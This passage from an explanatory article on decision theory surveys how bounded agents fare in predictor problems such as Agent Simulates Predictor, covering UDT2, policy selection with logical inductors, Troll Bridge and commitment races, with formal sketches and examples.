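A smaller f still doesn't help with a random N, because 30^(3L) is also greater than any number with L digits. The agent could get around this by pasting U's text into the proof. If the rest of the proof took 300 symbols, g would be about 10^1330, and a random N of 1,400 digits would be large enough. No real computer could finish any of these searches, so the argument shows only that a suitable program exists.

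### Whether the running-time assumption is necessary

One commenter doubted that the agent needs to mention its running time explicitly. The commenter argued that any proof of "if A()=a then U()=u" would have to rely on the same time limit, so an agent that searched for this simpler statement might do just as well. Slepnev replied that the question is whether the agent would find any proof of the simpler statement. He thought the explicit assumption made a proof easier, but conceded that the commenter might be right.

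The commenter then suggested how the missing proof might go. The agent could prove that its running time is below some function of the longest proof it considers, and that whatever it proves has a proof within that length. But the commenter noticed that an agent may easily prove a statement X without being able to prove "the agent proves X". They eventually agreed that the proof wasn't obviously short.

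For an agent with a preset limit on proof length, the commenter's original doubt seems justified. The limit bounds the agent's running time, and the agent can prove this bound without knowing what its search will find. The agent above has no preset limit, so to prove that it stops at length L, it would have to prove that the proofs it is still looking for exist at that length. Löb's theorem can sometimes turn this kind of circular reasoning into a valid proof, as it does for two proof-searching programs that cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for proofs of limited length. This makes it more plausible that an agent could do without the explicit assumption, but someone would still have to work out the proof for this agent and show that it is short enough.

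### Choosing how long to run

UDT was originally meant for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent returns. Slepnev concluded more generally that an agent can also control other facts about its own program. In the limited predictor problem, each theorem the agent uses has one premise about the agent's action and another about its running time. The agent makes both premises true by returning that action and stopping soon enough. In principle, it could control its memory use in the same way.

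The limited predictor problem is one of the easier cases because giving the same answer earlier never lowers the payoff. Slepnev's agent can handle other problems with this property, including the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where time makes no difference. Some world programs would require the agent to control its running time more finely. If a world program paid $1,000,000 only when the agent ran for an even number of steps, the agent would have to count its steps and add an idle one if the total would otherwise be odd. If a predictor rewarded only programs that were still running after N steps, the agent would have to waste time deliberately. Slepnev thought a sufficiently clever program could do such things, but he didn't write one because his problem didn't require it.

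Under bounded optimality, the standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the designer makes this choice by choosing the program. If the agent only ever faced the limited predictor problem, `return 1` would be a bounded-optimal program. Slepnev's agent has to discover from U's source code that there is a time limit, and the discovery helps only if the agent makes it before the limit has passed.

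## When being able to simulate the predictor lowers the payoff

In the limited predictor problem, the agent loses the million by finishing too late. An agent with all the time it needs can also lose it by learning the predictor's forecast. Gary Drescher described such a case in 2010 on a decision theory mailing list, and it became known as Agent Simulates Predictor.

The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has too little computation to run the agent, but it understands the agent's decision procedure and knows roughly how much computation the agent has. The agent has enough to run the predictor from start to finish, which has the same effect as looking inside the opaque box before choosing:

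| | Simulation shows a full box | Simulation shows an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns. Since the agent has worked out the forecast, it assigns that forecast a probability of one, treats it as fixed regardless of its own choice, and takes both boxes. The predictor can predict this without running the agent, because two-boxing is better in each column. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent's simulation correctly shows this. The agent gets $1,000, while a program that consists only of `return 1`, and so always one-boxes, gets $1,000,000.

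The story is consistent, although one reader objected that it contradicts itself because the forecast depends on the agent's choice while the agent treats the two as independent. The predictor's forecast and the agent's simulation are both correct. The agent's conclusion that one-boxing would yield nothing is also true in ordinary logic, but only because the agent doesn't one-box.

### Slepnev's formal version

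In 2011 Slepnev turned the story into two proof searches. The agent goes through all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the largest payoff it has proved. The predictor has a much lower limit, N:

```
def predictor():
    for theorem in theorems_plus(max_length=N):
        if theorem == "A() == 1": return 1
        if theorem == "A() == 2": return 2
    return 2
```

The function `theorems_plus` uses the agent's formal system plus an axiom stating that the agent's system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. M has to be large enough for the agent's search to include a full record of the predictor's run. If N is 1,000 and the alphabet has thirty symbols, the predictor checks about 10^1477 strings, so the record has at least that many symbols.

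The predictor could never run an agent that searches through proofs of this length, but it can find a short argument about it:

1. The agent's search covers the predictor's whole run, so the agent finds out how much money is in the opaque box. Call this amount X.
2. The agent therefore proves that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + 1,000.
3. If it one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof, according to which one-boxing yields at least X + 1,000.
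4. One-boxing can't yield two different amounts, so the two proofs together imply that the agent doesn't one-box. But a record of the agent's run would prove that it does. The agent's system would then be inconsistent, and the extra axiom rules this out.
5. The agent therefore two-boxes.

The argument works for any X, so the predictor can find the proof without having its own forecast in advance. It then leaves the box empty, and X turns out to be zero.

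### Set theory against arithmetic

The forum user orthonormal examined two more cases in a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. One program reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only truths, but PA can't prove the same about ZFC.

In both cases, the agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes.

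Both results rely on a lemma. Suppose a program always returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof of a limit on its running time. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it returns 1. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does. Conversely, if the program returns 1, it does so within the time limit, and PA can prove this by writing out the run. That PA proof may be very long, but the ZFC proof can be short because it only has to show that the PA proof exists.

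In the first case, the agent considers only ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, while the predictor searches for proofs in PA without a limit. The agent can't simulate such a long search, but it can use the lemma to prove that PA proves "the agent one-boxes" exactly when the agent one-boxes. The box is therefore full exactly when the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff before this one. If it did, it would take the action named in that proof and receive a different amount, so ZFC would have proved something false. The agent therefore one-boxes, and since its run is finite, PA can prove this and the predictor fills the box.

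The second case swaps the systems. The predictor searches for ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches PA proofs long enough to include a record of the predictor's run. The lemma now applies to the predictor. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, PA proves that it does, so the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, PA proves that too. The highest payoff the agent can then prove is $1,000, from two-boxing, so it again takes both boxes. ZFC can rule out misleading proofs in both branches because it proves that PA is sound. For large enough N, this argument takes fewer than N symbols, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

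The two cases differ in both axioms and computation, so comparing them doesn't show which makes the difference. The agent that gets the million has stronger axioms and less computation than its predictor, while the other has the reverse. But stronger axioms would not help an agent that can simulate the predictor. If the box were full, the agent would find out, prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and take both boxes. The predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent one-boxes, and a sound system can't prove this about an agent that two-boxes. So the box must be empty whatever axioms the agent uses, as long as it acts on the highest payoff it can prove.

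### When the agent can't trust the predictor

In Slepnev's version and in orthonormal's second case, the predictor's system can prove that the agent's system is consistent, but the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's is. The agent is then arguably right to two-box, because it can't rule out that the predictor's system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a predictor using one might find a proof of one-boxing or of two-boxing first, regardless of what the agent does. If the agent has no proof that the forecast will match its choice, it might as well take the extra $1,000.

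Better axioms can't give both programs this kind of trust. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If two such systems could each prove the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

One reply is that the agent's proofs differ from those of an agent that is unsure about the predictor. The agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000, whereas an unsure agent couldn't prove what one-boxing yields. If the agent had proved that it doesn't one-box, it could prove any payoff for one-boxing, because a false premise implies anything. It proves only the $0 payoff since it simulates a predictor that left the box empty because the agent was going to two-box.

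Doubts about the predictor also matter less if the agent can assign them a probability. Suppose the agent believes with probability s that the predictor is sound, so that the forecast matches the agent's choice, and assumes that otherwise the forecast is independent of that choice. One-boxing is then better by 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars on average. This is positive whenever s is above 0.1 percent, and few mathematicians would doubt the consistency of ZFC enough to put s below that. But the calculation applies only before the agent simulates the predictor. Afterwards the agent knows the forecast, so its earlier trust in the predictor no longer matters.

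A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that simulating the predictor should make one-boxing more attractive, because the agent can see how well the predictor models it. Another pointed out that finding the prediction only hurts an agent that uses it. An agent could simulate the predictor, ignore the result and one-box, and it would get the million if the predictor could foresee this. Slepnev's agent can't ignore the result, because it always takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.

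### Simulating an opponent by accident

An agent can also learn too much when it isn't trying to predict anyone. Wei Dai described an example in a 2011 mailing-list message, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Two UDT agents, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma once. Both know that A has 10^100 steps to decide and B has 3^^^3.

The number 3^^^3, a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, is far more than B needs. If a full record of A's run took 10^200 symbols, a blind search through all strings of that length would take about 30^(10^200) steps. A tower of five threes is already larger.

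B only tries to work out what follows from playing C and from playing D. But one of the proofs it considers runs A step by step and shows what A returns. Once B finds that proof, it treats A's move as fixed, so it defects. Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem.

A can't simulate B, but it can work out by general reasoning that B will defect, so it defects too and both get 1. If B also had only 10^100 steps, neither could simulate the other, and two agents using the same decision theory might be able to treat their moves as linked and get 3 each. In that case, B's extra steps make both players worse off.

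### Finishing early and being hard to predict

Drescher's problem turns a two-player game into a single-agent variant of Newcomb's problem. In an April 2010 message, Dai used the same method to construct two more problems that UDT handles badly. In the first, the predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation one-boxes within that time. The agent itself gets 10^200 steps to decide. As in Slepnev's limited predictor problem, which has the same structure, the extra steps only harm an agent that uses them.

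This differs from Drescher's problem, where an agent can think for any length of time if the predictor can tell that it will eventually one-box. Dai wrote that UDT seems to think for too long in both problems, but he wasn't sure whether it fails for the same reason.

Dai's second problem is nearly the opposite of his first. The agent can choose one of a million boxes. The predictor has used 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts it could find, to predict the choice. It has put $1 million in every box except the one it predicted the agent would take. The agent gets 10^100 + 10^50 steps and doesn't have the predictor's source code.

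An agent that takes the first box because the boxes look alike is easy to predict and would get nothing. An agent with a physical source of random numbers could pick a box at random and would miss the money only once in a million tries. A deterministic agent could start with some number, apply a scrambling formula repeatedly for slightly more than 10^100 steps, and use the last six digits of the result to choose a box. If the formula has no shortcut, the predictor can't finish the calculation and does no better than chance, even though the agent's advantage of 10^50 steps is tiny compared with its budget.

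The two problems reward opposite habits:

| Agent's method | Predictor that simulates for 10^100 steps | Million boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, or the first of the million, at once | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Makes the same choice after 10^100 + 1 steps of idling | $0 | $0 if the predictor sees through the idling |
| Scrambles for just over 10^100 steps to choose a box | $0 or $1,000 | $999,999 on average |

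The second row shows that running for a long time isn't enough to make an agent unpredictable. If the agent idles and then takes the first box, a short proof can reveal its choice. Dai concluded more generally that many properties of a decision computation besides its final output can affect the agent's surroundings.

### The game of writing numbers

Drescher's predictor gains nothing when the agent does badly, but an opponent often does. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

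The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. So the human writes 9 and expects the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does, because 1 is the most it can get against 9. (Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so have no reason to write 0.) An even split would have given the agent $5. As in Chicken, the agent does worse because the opponent can count on it to adapt.

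Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent gives the human an "epistemic high ground" or a first-mover advantage. The human still has to know that the agent will adapt, because writing 9 earns nothing against a player who always writes 5. If a share q of opponents adapt and the rest always write 5, writing 9 earns 9q dollars on average, while writing 5 earns $5 against either kind. Writing 9 is therefore better only if the human expects more than five in nine opponents to adapt.

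Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 work. In the LessWrong discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Dai wrote that he couldn't find the game in that work and that, as far as he knew, he had come up with it himself. He believed that Drescher had developed Agent Simulates Predictor as a simplified version of the game, just as Newcomb's problem is a simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma.

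### Whether the problem is fair

Chris Leong started that discussion by asking whether the agent is at fault for its loss in Agent Simulates Predictor. No decision procedure can do well on every problem. A problem could, for example, reward agents that choose the alphabetically first option because it is first, and punish all others. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, calls such problems unfair. It defends Newcomb's problem as fair because the forecast depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

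Leong doubted that this defence covers Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor can follow an agent's reasoning only up to a certain complexity. Two agents might both take one box, one because its whole code is `return 1` and the other because of a long calculation that the predictor can't follow. The first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, although they make the same decision.

Dai replied that he would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this problem captures an aspect of bargaining. Leong answered that real problems can be unfair too, since in some games other players have a reason to eliminate anyone who is too rational. Leong was looking for a class of problems in which a single procedure could get the best result every time.

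Dai also saw no reason to define such a class so that it excludes this problem, because solving it didn't seem to require doing worse elsewhere. If one decision theory does well only on problems like this and another does well only on the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. Leong's intuition had been that doing well here means doing badly elsewhere, but he said a draft he had written since asking the question used a similar idea.

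This argument assumes that the agent can identify the problem safely. If the agent identifies it by simulating the predictor, it already knows the forecast when it chooses a theory. In Dai's first variant, the agent may also use up the 10^100 steps before it recognises the problem. The predictor has to forecast the combined agent, including the part that sorts problems, so that part must be simple enough for the predictor to follow.

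Another participant had defined three classes of problems that are fair for UDT: single-player games with a fixed tree of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic, which deals with statements about what a formal system can prove. The classes are essentially equivalent, and Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. The participant agreed with Leong that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but had found no suitable class for programs without oracles, so it is unclear how much this exclusion proves. An oracle finds every proof at once, while Drescher's problem depends on one program having time for a simulation that another can't run.

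According to a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a predictor can always be designed to work against a particular decision algorithm, so every algorithm must lose on some problems. A loss alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is badly designed. But Agent Simulates Predictor is less arbitrary than the alphabetical problem, which an agent can win only by ignoring its payoff and following the alphabet. Drescher's predictor rewards any agent it can predict will one-box, whatever the agent's reasons, and the ZFC agent in orthonormal's first case gets the million while choosing the highest payoff it can prove.

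*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* makes its strongest case for fairness by treating the problem as one of a long series. In each instance, the agent and the predictor have enough computation to simulate all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, the kind of forecaster Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, so it eventually learns any policy the agent follows consistently. The agent's source code then matters only through that policy. Suppose the predictor starts by forecasting two-boxing and needs fifty instances to learn that an agent one-boxes. Over a thousand instances, this agent gets $950 million, while one that always two-boxes gets $1 million.

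A logical inductor is not guaranteed to learn within any set time, so it could need far more than fifty instances. The agent's reason to one-box also comes from later instances. If the agent knows this is its last problem of this kind and cares only about the money it can still win, it has the same reason as before to take both boxes. A predictor with enough computation to work this out will leave the opaque box empty.

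## Choosing a policy before simulating

An agent that can simulate its predictor loses the million because it learns the forecast before it chooses. It could instead decide how it will act on whatever it computes, and only then run the simulation and carry out that decision. Several proposals turn this idea into an algorithm, and in all of them the hard part is deciding how early the agent should choose.

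### Deciding which program to become

Wei Dai proposed UDT2 in January 2011 to solve the unintentional simulation problem. There, agent A has 10^100 steps, agent B has 3^^^3, and B defects in the prisoner's dilemma after coming across a proof of A's move. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, the agent doesn't choose C or D directly. It chooses a program to turn into and the time at which to do so. Dai assumes a "math intuition module", a hypothetical component that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent interrupts it at regular intervals:

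```
def S(x):
    while True:
        run(math_module, steps=PERIOD)
        t = steps used so far
        T = the program with the highest expected utility,
            given "S, on input x, becomes T at time t"
        if T != KEEP_THINKING:
            return T(x)
```

The agent can choose `KEEP_THINKING` as one of its programs, so at each interrupt it compares acting now with thinking for another period. Because t is part of the statement, the comparison includes any effects of the time the agent has used.

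For the prisoner's dilemma, Dai suggests that both agents turn into a program he calls K:

```
def K():
    a = successor(A, max_steps=LIMIT)
    b = successor(B, max_steps=LIMIT)
    return "C" if a == K and b == K else "D"
```

The function `successor` runs an agent's original code for at most `LIMIT` steps and returns the program it turns into, if any. Suppose `LIMIT` is 10^95 and A becomes K at step 10^90. If simulating one step takes ten steps, K needs at most 2 × 10^96 steps to run both agents, so A answers well within its limit of 10^100 steps.

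B may still come across a simulation of A, but it now shows only that A becomes K, not which move A will make. B can then easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K within the limit. Both cooperate and get 3 if B does so; otherwise B gets at most 1. So B also becomes K, and because it must do so by step 10^95, the rest of its 3^^^3 steps are useless to it.

Becoming K is also safe for A. If B becomes anything else, K defects, so A does as well as it would have by defecting. But cooperation requires both agents to pick the same K. If A chooses a limit of 10^95 and B chooses 10^96, neither finds that the other has become an identical program, and both defect. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare source code as text, have the same weakness.

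UDT2 can also coordinate an agent with its own copies. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses option A and the other chooses B. The copies can't communicate. Each copy can turn into the program "choose A if the number is 1, otherwise B". This works if the module estimates that the copies' choices of program are correlated. The opposite assignment would be equally good, so the copies also have to break the tie in the same way.

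Dai thought that UDT2 solves Agent Simulates Predictor and his own two variants of Newcomb's problem, but he left out the details. Presumably the agent would turn into `return 1` before the module had worked out the forecast. Against the predictor that simulates it for 10^100 steps, it would have to do so within those steps. In the million-box variant, it would turn into a program that scrambles numbers for slightly more than 10^100 steps. All this requires a module whose early probabilities are good enough to show that stopping is better than thinking longer. Dai didn't specify such a module, and he wrote when reposting the proposal that he was no longer very happy with it.

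### Keeping the forecast unknown

With Nesov's diagonal step, an agent contradicts any early proof about its own action. In 2012 Nesov suggested applying the same rule to the predictor's action. He assumes a predictor that forecasts one-boxing only if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing otherwise:

```
def A():
    for theorem in theorems(steps=M):
        if theorem == "predictor() == 1": return 2
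    return the action with the largest proved payoff
```

If the agent proved within M steps that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would have proved something false. This can't happen if the predictor's formal system is sound, so the agent finishes its M steps without learning that the box is full. Nesov hoped the agent could still prove "if A()=1 then predictor()=1" and take one box for that reason.

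Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then forecast two-boxing. Nesov replied that the instruction is there to keep the forecast unknown, and that the agent never carries it out. Dai objected that if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a record of its run proves this, and an agent that goes through all proofs of that length must find the record. The diagonal step could prevent that only by making the predictor forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it gets that far. M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and too small for a simulation of the predictor.

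The agent therefore gets the million by stopping early, as in UDT2, and someone has to choose the number of steps, M. It must be large enough for the agent to prove the conditional statement but too small for the agent to learn the forecast.

Dai thought the difficulty of recognising opponents might be fatal to this approach. The code above avoids this difficulty because the designer has already identified the predictor and named it `predictor`. A general-purpose agent would have to find the predictor inside a world program, where it might not be a separate piece of code.

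Nesov suggested that the agent might keep many kinds of facts unpredictable, including the contents of the opaque box as well as its opponents' moves, as long as it could still predict them by assuming what it would do. He thought that an agent might control an event when the event is unpredictable to it except under such an assumption, and that an agent would want to control as many events as possible. He left formalising the idea and proving that both programs one-box as an open problem.

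### Policy selection with a logical inductor

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, replaces Dai's hypothetical module with a logical inductor, which at least has a precise definition. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems and handles the nth one like this:

```
def Agent(n):
    early  = market(day=f(n))
    policy = the policy with the highest expected payoff,
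             according to early
    late   = market(day=n)
    return policy(late)
```

The function f grows with n but stays well below n. A policy is a program that receives the probabilities from day n and returns an action. It can be as simple as "take one box whatever the probabilities are" or "take the action with the highest expected payoff on day n". Choosing a policy early can therefore leave nearly all the computation to the later market.

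In Demski's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor also uses a logical inductor but stops it sooner than the agent does. Suppose the agent picks a policy on day f(n) = 1,000 and acts on day n = 1,000,000, while the predictor stops on day 30,000. The predictor fills the opaque box if its inductor then gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent. On day 1,000 the agent can't yet compute this forecast, but it may have learned from earlier problems that the forecast follows its policy. It expects $1,000,000 from always taking one box, but only $1,000 from waiting until day n and taking the action that looks best then, because that action will be two-boxing. So it picks the policy of one-boxing.

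By day 30,000, the predictor has had time to compute that the agent picked a policy of taking one box, so it fills the box. On day 1,000,000, the agent can see that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

A policy of one-boxing 96 percent of the time would also satisfy this predictor and would earn $40 more on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the agent does best by one-boxing every time, because each percentage point less would gain it $10 and lose it $10,000.

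The agent also needs to learn how well each policy does. Learning agents usually try a random action now and then, but *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post from the same year, explains why this gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. If the agent usually takes both boxes and the predictor can't foresee the random exceptions, the opaque box is empty whenever the agent tries one-boxing, so the agent learns that one-boxing yields nothing. Under policy selection, the agent occasionally tries a random policy, picked using numbers that the market can't predict on day 1,000 but the predictor can compute by day 30,000. The agent therefore learns what happens when others foresee that it will one-box.

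The list of candidate policies has to grow slowly. When an agent picks the option that looks best among many uncertain ones, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. A trader can profit from this error by betting against all the top-ranked policies at once, which corrects the prices, but only if the list is short enough for the trader to go through.

The method also works in counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version in which Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, even though paying after heads just loses $10.

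Omega can replace the coin with a distant digit of π, counting an even digit as heads. An agent that has computed that the digit is even will refuse to pay. One of the obstacles in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a similar problem, in which the agent knows a bit that its predictor doesn't. With policy selection, the agent pays as long as the market can't yet predict the digit on day f(n).

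Policy selection probably fails in Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as a random experiment. Crossing for any other reason is safe. Suppose the formal system proved that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The system can therefore prove that if the explosion is provable, crossing does lead to it. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent stops crossing except in experiments. A slower f only delays this, because the early market eventually reaches the proof too.

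Demski presented this as a sketch that he hadn't checked in detail. A commenter didn't believe it and suggested working out what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. The reply was that such a trader would probably go broke as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing is bad, at least in versions of logical induction where a statement's price jumps to one dollar once it has a proof.

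### Too early and too late

Suppose that in the example above, the market's estimates for the different policies become reliable around day 500. The result then depends on when the agent chooses:

| Day of the choice | What the agent knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost nothing | arbitrary |
| 1,000 | how the forecast depends on its policy | one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | the forecast itself | two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

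If the predictor stopped on day 200, the agent would have no good day for choosing a policy. The agent also can't calculate when its estimates become reliable, because the theorems about logical induction give no bound on how long this takes. An early market might favour a policy that ignores everything the agent learns afterwards.

Different problems also need different choices of f. If the market can predict Omega's digit of π by day 300, an agent that chooses on day 1,000 will refuse to pay. A slower f would fix this case, but the agent would then rely on less reliable estimates in all the other cases too. Demski considers this a real trade-off and calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f.

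In some problems, an agent may already know too much even if it chooses its policy at the earliest opportunity. Suppose a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant flowers than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But a designer might reasonably give the market facts about the agent, or the agent's sensory data, from the first day. The agent would then know that it exists before it chose anything and would see no reason to plant.

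A reply to the forum question *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can adopt the policy of thinking for longer, predicting the other player's move and copying it, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate. The agent has to think for a while to find this policy, but if it thinks for too long, it already knows the other player's move and can't see what the policy would achieve. The reply adds that the agent should still think for as long as it can, and that only the choice of policy has to come early.

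One commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggested adding another stage, so that the market on day f(f(n)) decides how to use the market on day f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on related methods, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but lead to more silly decisions, because an earlier market makes the first choice. Soto argued that no general method can remove the trade-off between choosing too early, with too little information, and choosing too late, with too much. To know exactly which information to ignore, an agent would have to think about that information at length, and so learn it, or happen to start with the right beliefs. He concluded that the practical task is to find an f that suits the problems agents meet.

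### Why proof search may leave no suitable moment

An agent that relies on proofs rather than probabilities could also try to choose its policy early, but this probably won't work, according to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. The comment's example resembles Slepnev's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, with Peano arithmetic as the agent's formal system. The predictor again has far fewer steps than the agent, but it has an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

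If the agent had far fewer steps, it would do well. It could prove that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof that it does, so the predictor will find that proof and fill the box. It wouldn't need to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound, because it would run out of steps before proving that any other choice has a higher payoff.

An agent with more steps has to decide for itself to stop there. It would need to prove that one-boxing now yields $1,000,000 and that thinking for longer can't yield more. This requires a proof length at which two conditions hold:

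- The agent can prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to foresee its action.
- The agent can verify that the predictor proves nothing false in the time it has. Otherwise it can't rule out that the predictor will wrongly expect one-boxing, in which case taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000.

Peano arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent can still check the predictor's limited search line by line, but by the time it finishes, it knows the forecast. According to the comment, it is very unlikely that both conditions can hold at one length, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but the comment doesn't include a proof.

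A logical inductor can learn from earlier problems to trust a stronger formal system's results within some time limit, so it doesn't have to verify the predictor's reasoning. On day 1,000 the agent might therefore assign 99 percent probability to the forecast matching its policy, long before it could check. Always one-boxing would then be worth about $990,000 on average. According to the comment, a suitable period quite likely exists for this kind of agent, but this too is a judgement rather than a theorem.

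### The race to commit first

Drescher's predictor only reacts to the agent. When two agents choose policies early, each wants the other to react. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will hurry to commit before others do. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment it learns about, and can gain by making others give in to its own, as a driver in Chicken wins by being the first to throw away the steering wheel.

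Here, an agent commits second if it has already worked out the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of clock time. Thinking about the opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, even if the two never communicate. Kokotajlo credits Scott Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with describing the problem before he did.

Suppose a driver in Chicken gains 1 if only the other driver swerves, loses 1 if it alone swerves, and loses 10 in a crash. An agent believes that if it commits to driving straight, there is a 90 percent chance that the other driver will find out and swerve, and a 10 percent chance that the other driver has already committed too. Committing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average. If the agent waits, it expects the other driver to commit and force it to swerve, which is worth −1. So the agent commits. If the other driver reasons the same way, both drive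 straight and each lose 10.

Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing a single move, because a policy has to cover everything the agent might learn. The race leaves the agents less time for this decision and forces them to make it with poorer estimates. Even if both try to choose from a position of ignorance, they may start from different beliefs and so choose incompatible policies.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair agreement, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into a war neither wanted.

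One objection is that agents intelligent enough to make such commitments would foresee the disaster and choose better ones. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be first makes them commit before they have thought that far. Another objection is that an agent that falls for "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for many similar bad arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He also says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

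A policy can make it unprofitable to commit first. Suppose the two drivers could agree to toss a coin over who swerves, which would be worth 0 to each on average. If one commits to driving straight instead, the other can respond by driving straight with probability r. The first driver then gets (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r on average, which is below 0 if r is above 1/11. But with r near 1/11, the second driver loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for swerving. The second driver therefore has to choose the policy before learning of the commitment, and the first has to know about the policy. The two also have to agree that the coin toss is fair, which raises Kokotajlo's problem with the two bargaining formulas again.

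Demski thinks that agents using policy selection might settle on NicerBot in the prisoner's dilemma. NicerBot cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. If one NicerBot expects another to cooperate 60 percent of the time, it might cooperate 61 percent of the time, and their estimates of each other rise until both always cooperate. But this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain by cooperating a little less often. A shrewd opponent might also refuse to cooperate until the agent learned to be more generous. Demski expects the outcome to change a lot if the two agents use different functions f, and he considers the game theory of such agents an open question.

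An agent that chooses its policy early can still learn, because the policy can include studying its opponent and responding to what it finds. This answers the complaint that such agents are afraid of information, but it doesn't avoid Soto's trade-off. The agent still has to decide early which information may influence its action. Others can exploit its willingness to adapt if it allows too much, and it may crash into someone it could have avoided if it allows too little.

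*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a partial remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its starting beliefs to include it and re-evaluates its commitment using the revised beliefs. For example, a driver could withdraw its commitment after realising that the other driver might commit too. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for this approach. The race could continue in another form, because an opponent might influence which possibilities the agent becomes aware of.

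An agent could also stay out of the race by always using whatever it has computed and ignoring only what it has observed. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor and get $1,000.

### Whether the agent would keep its policy

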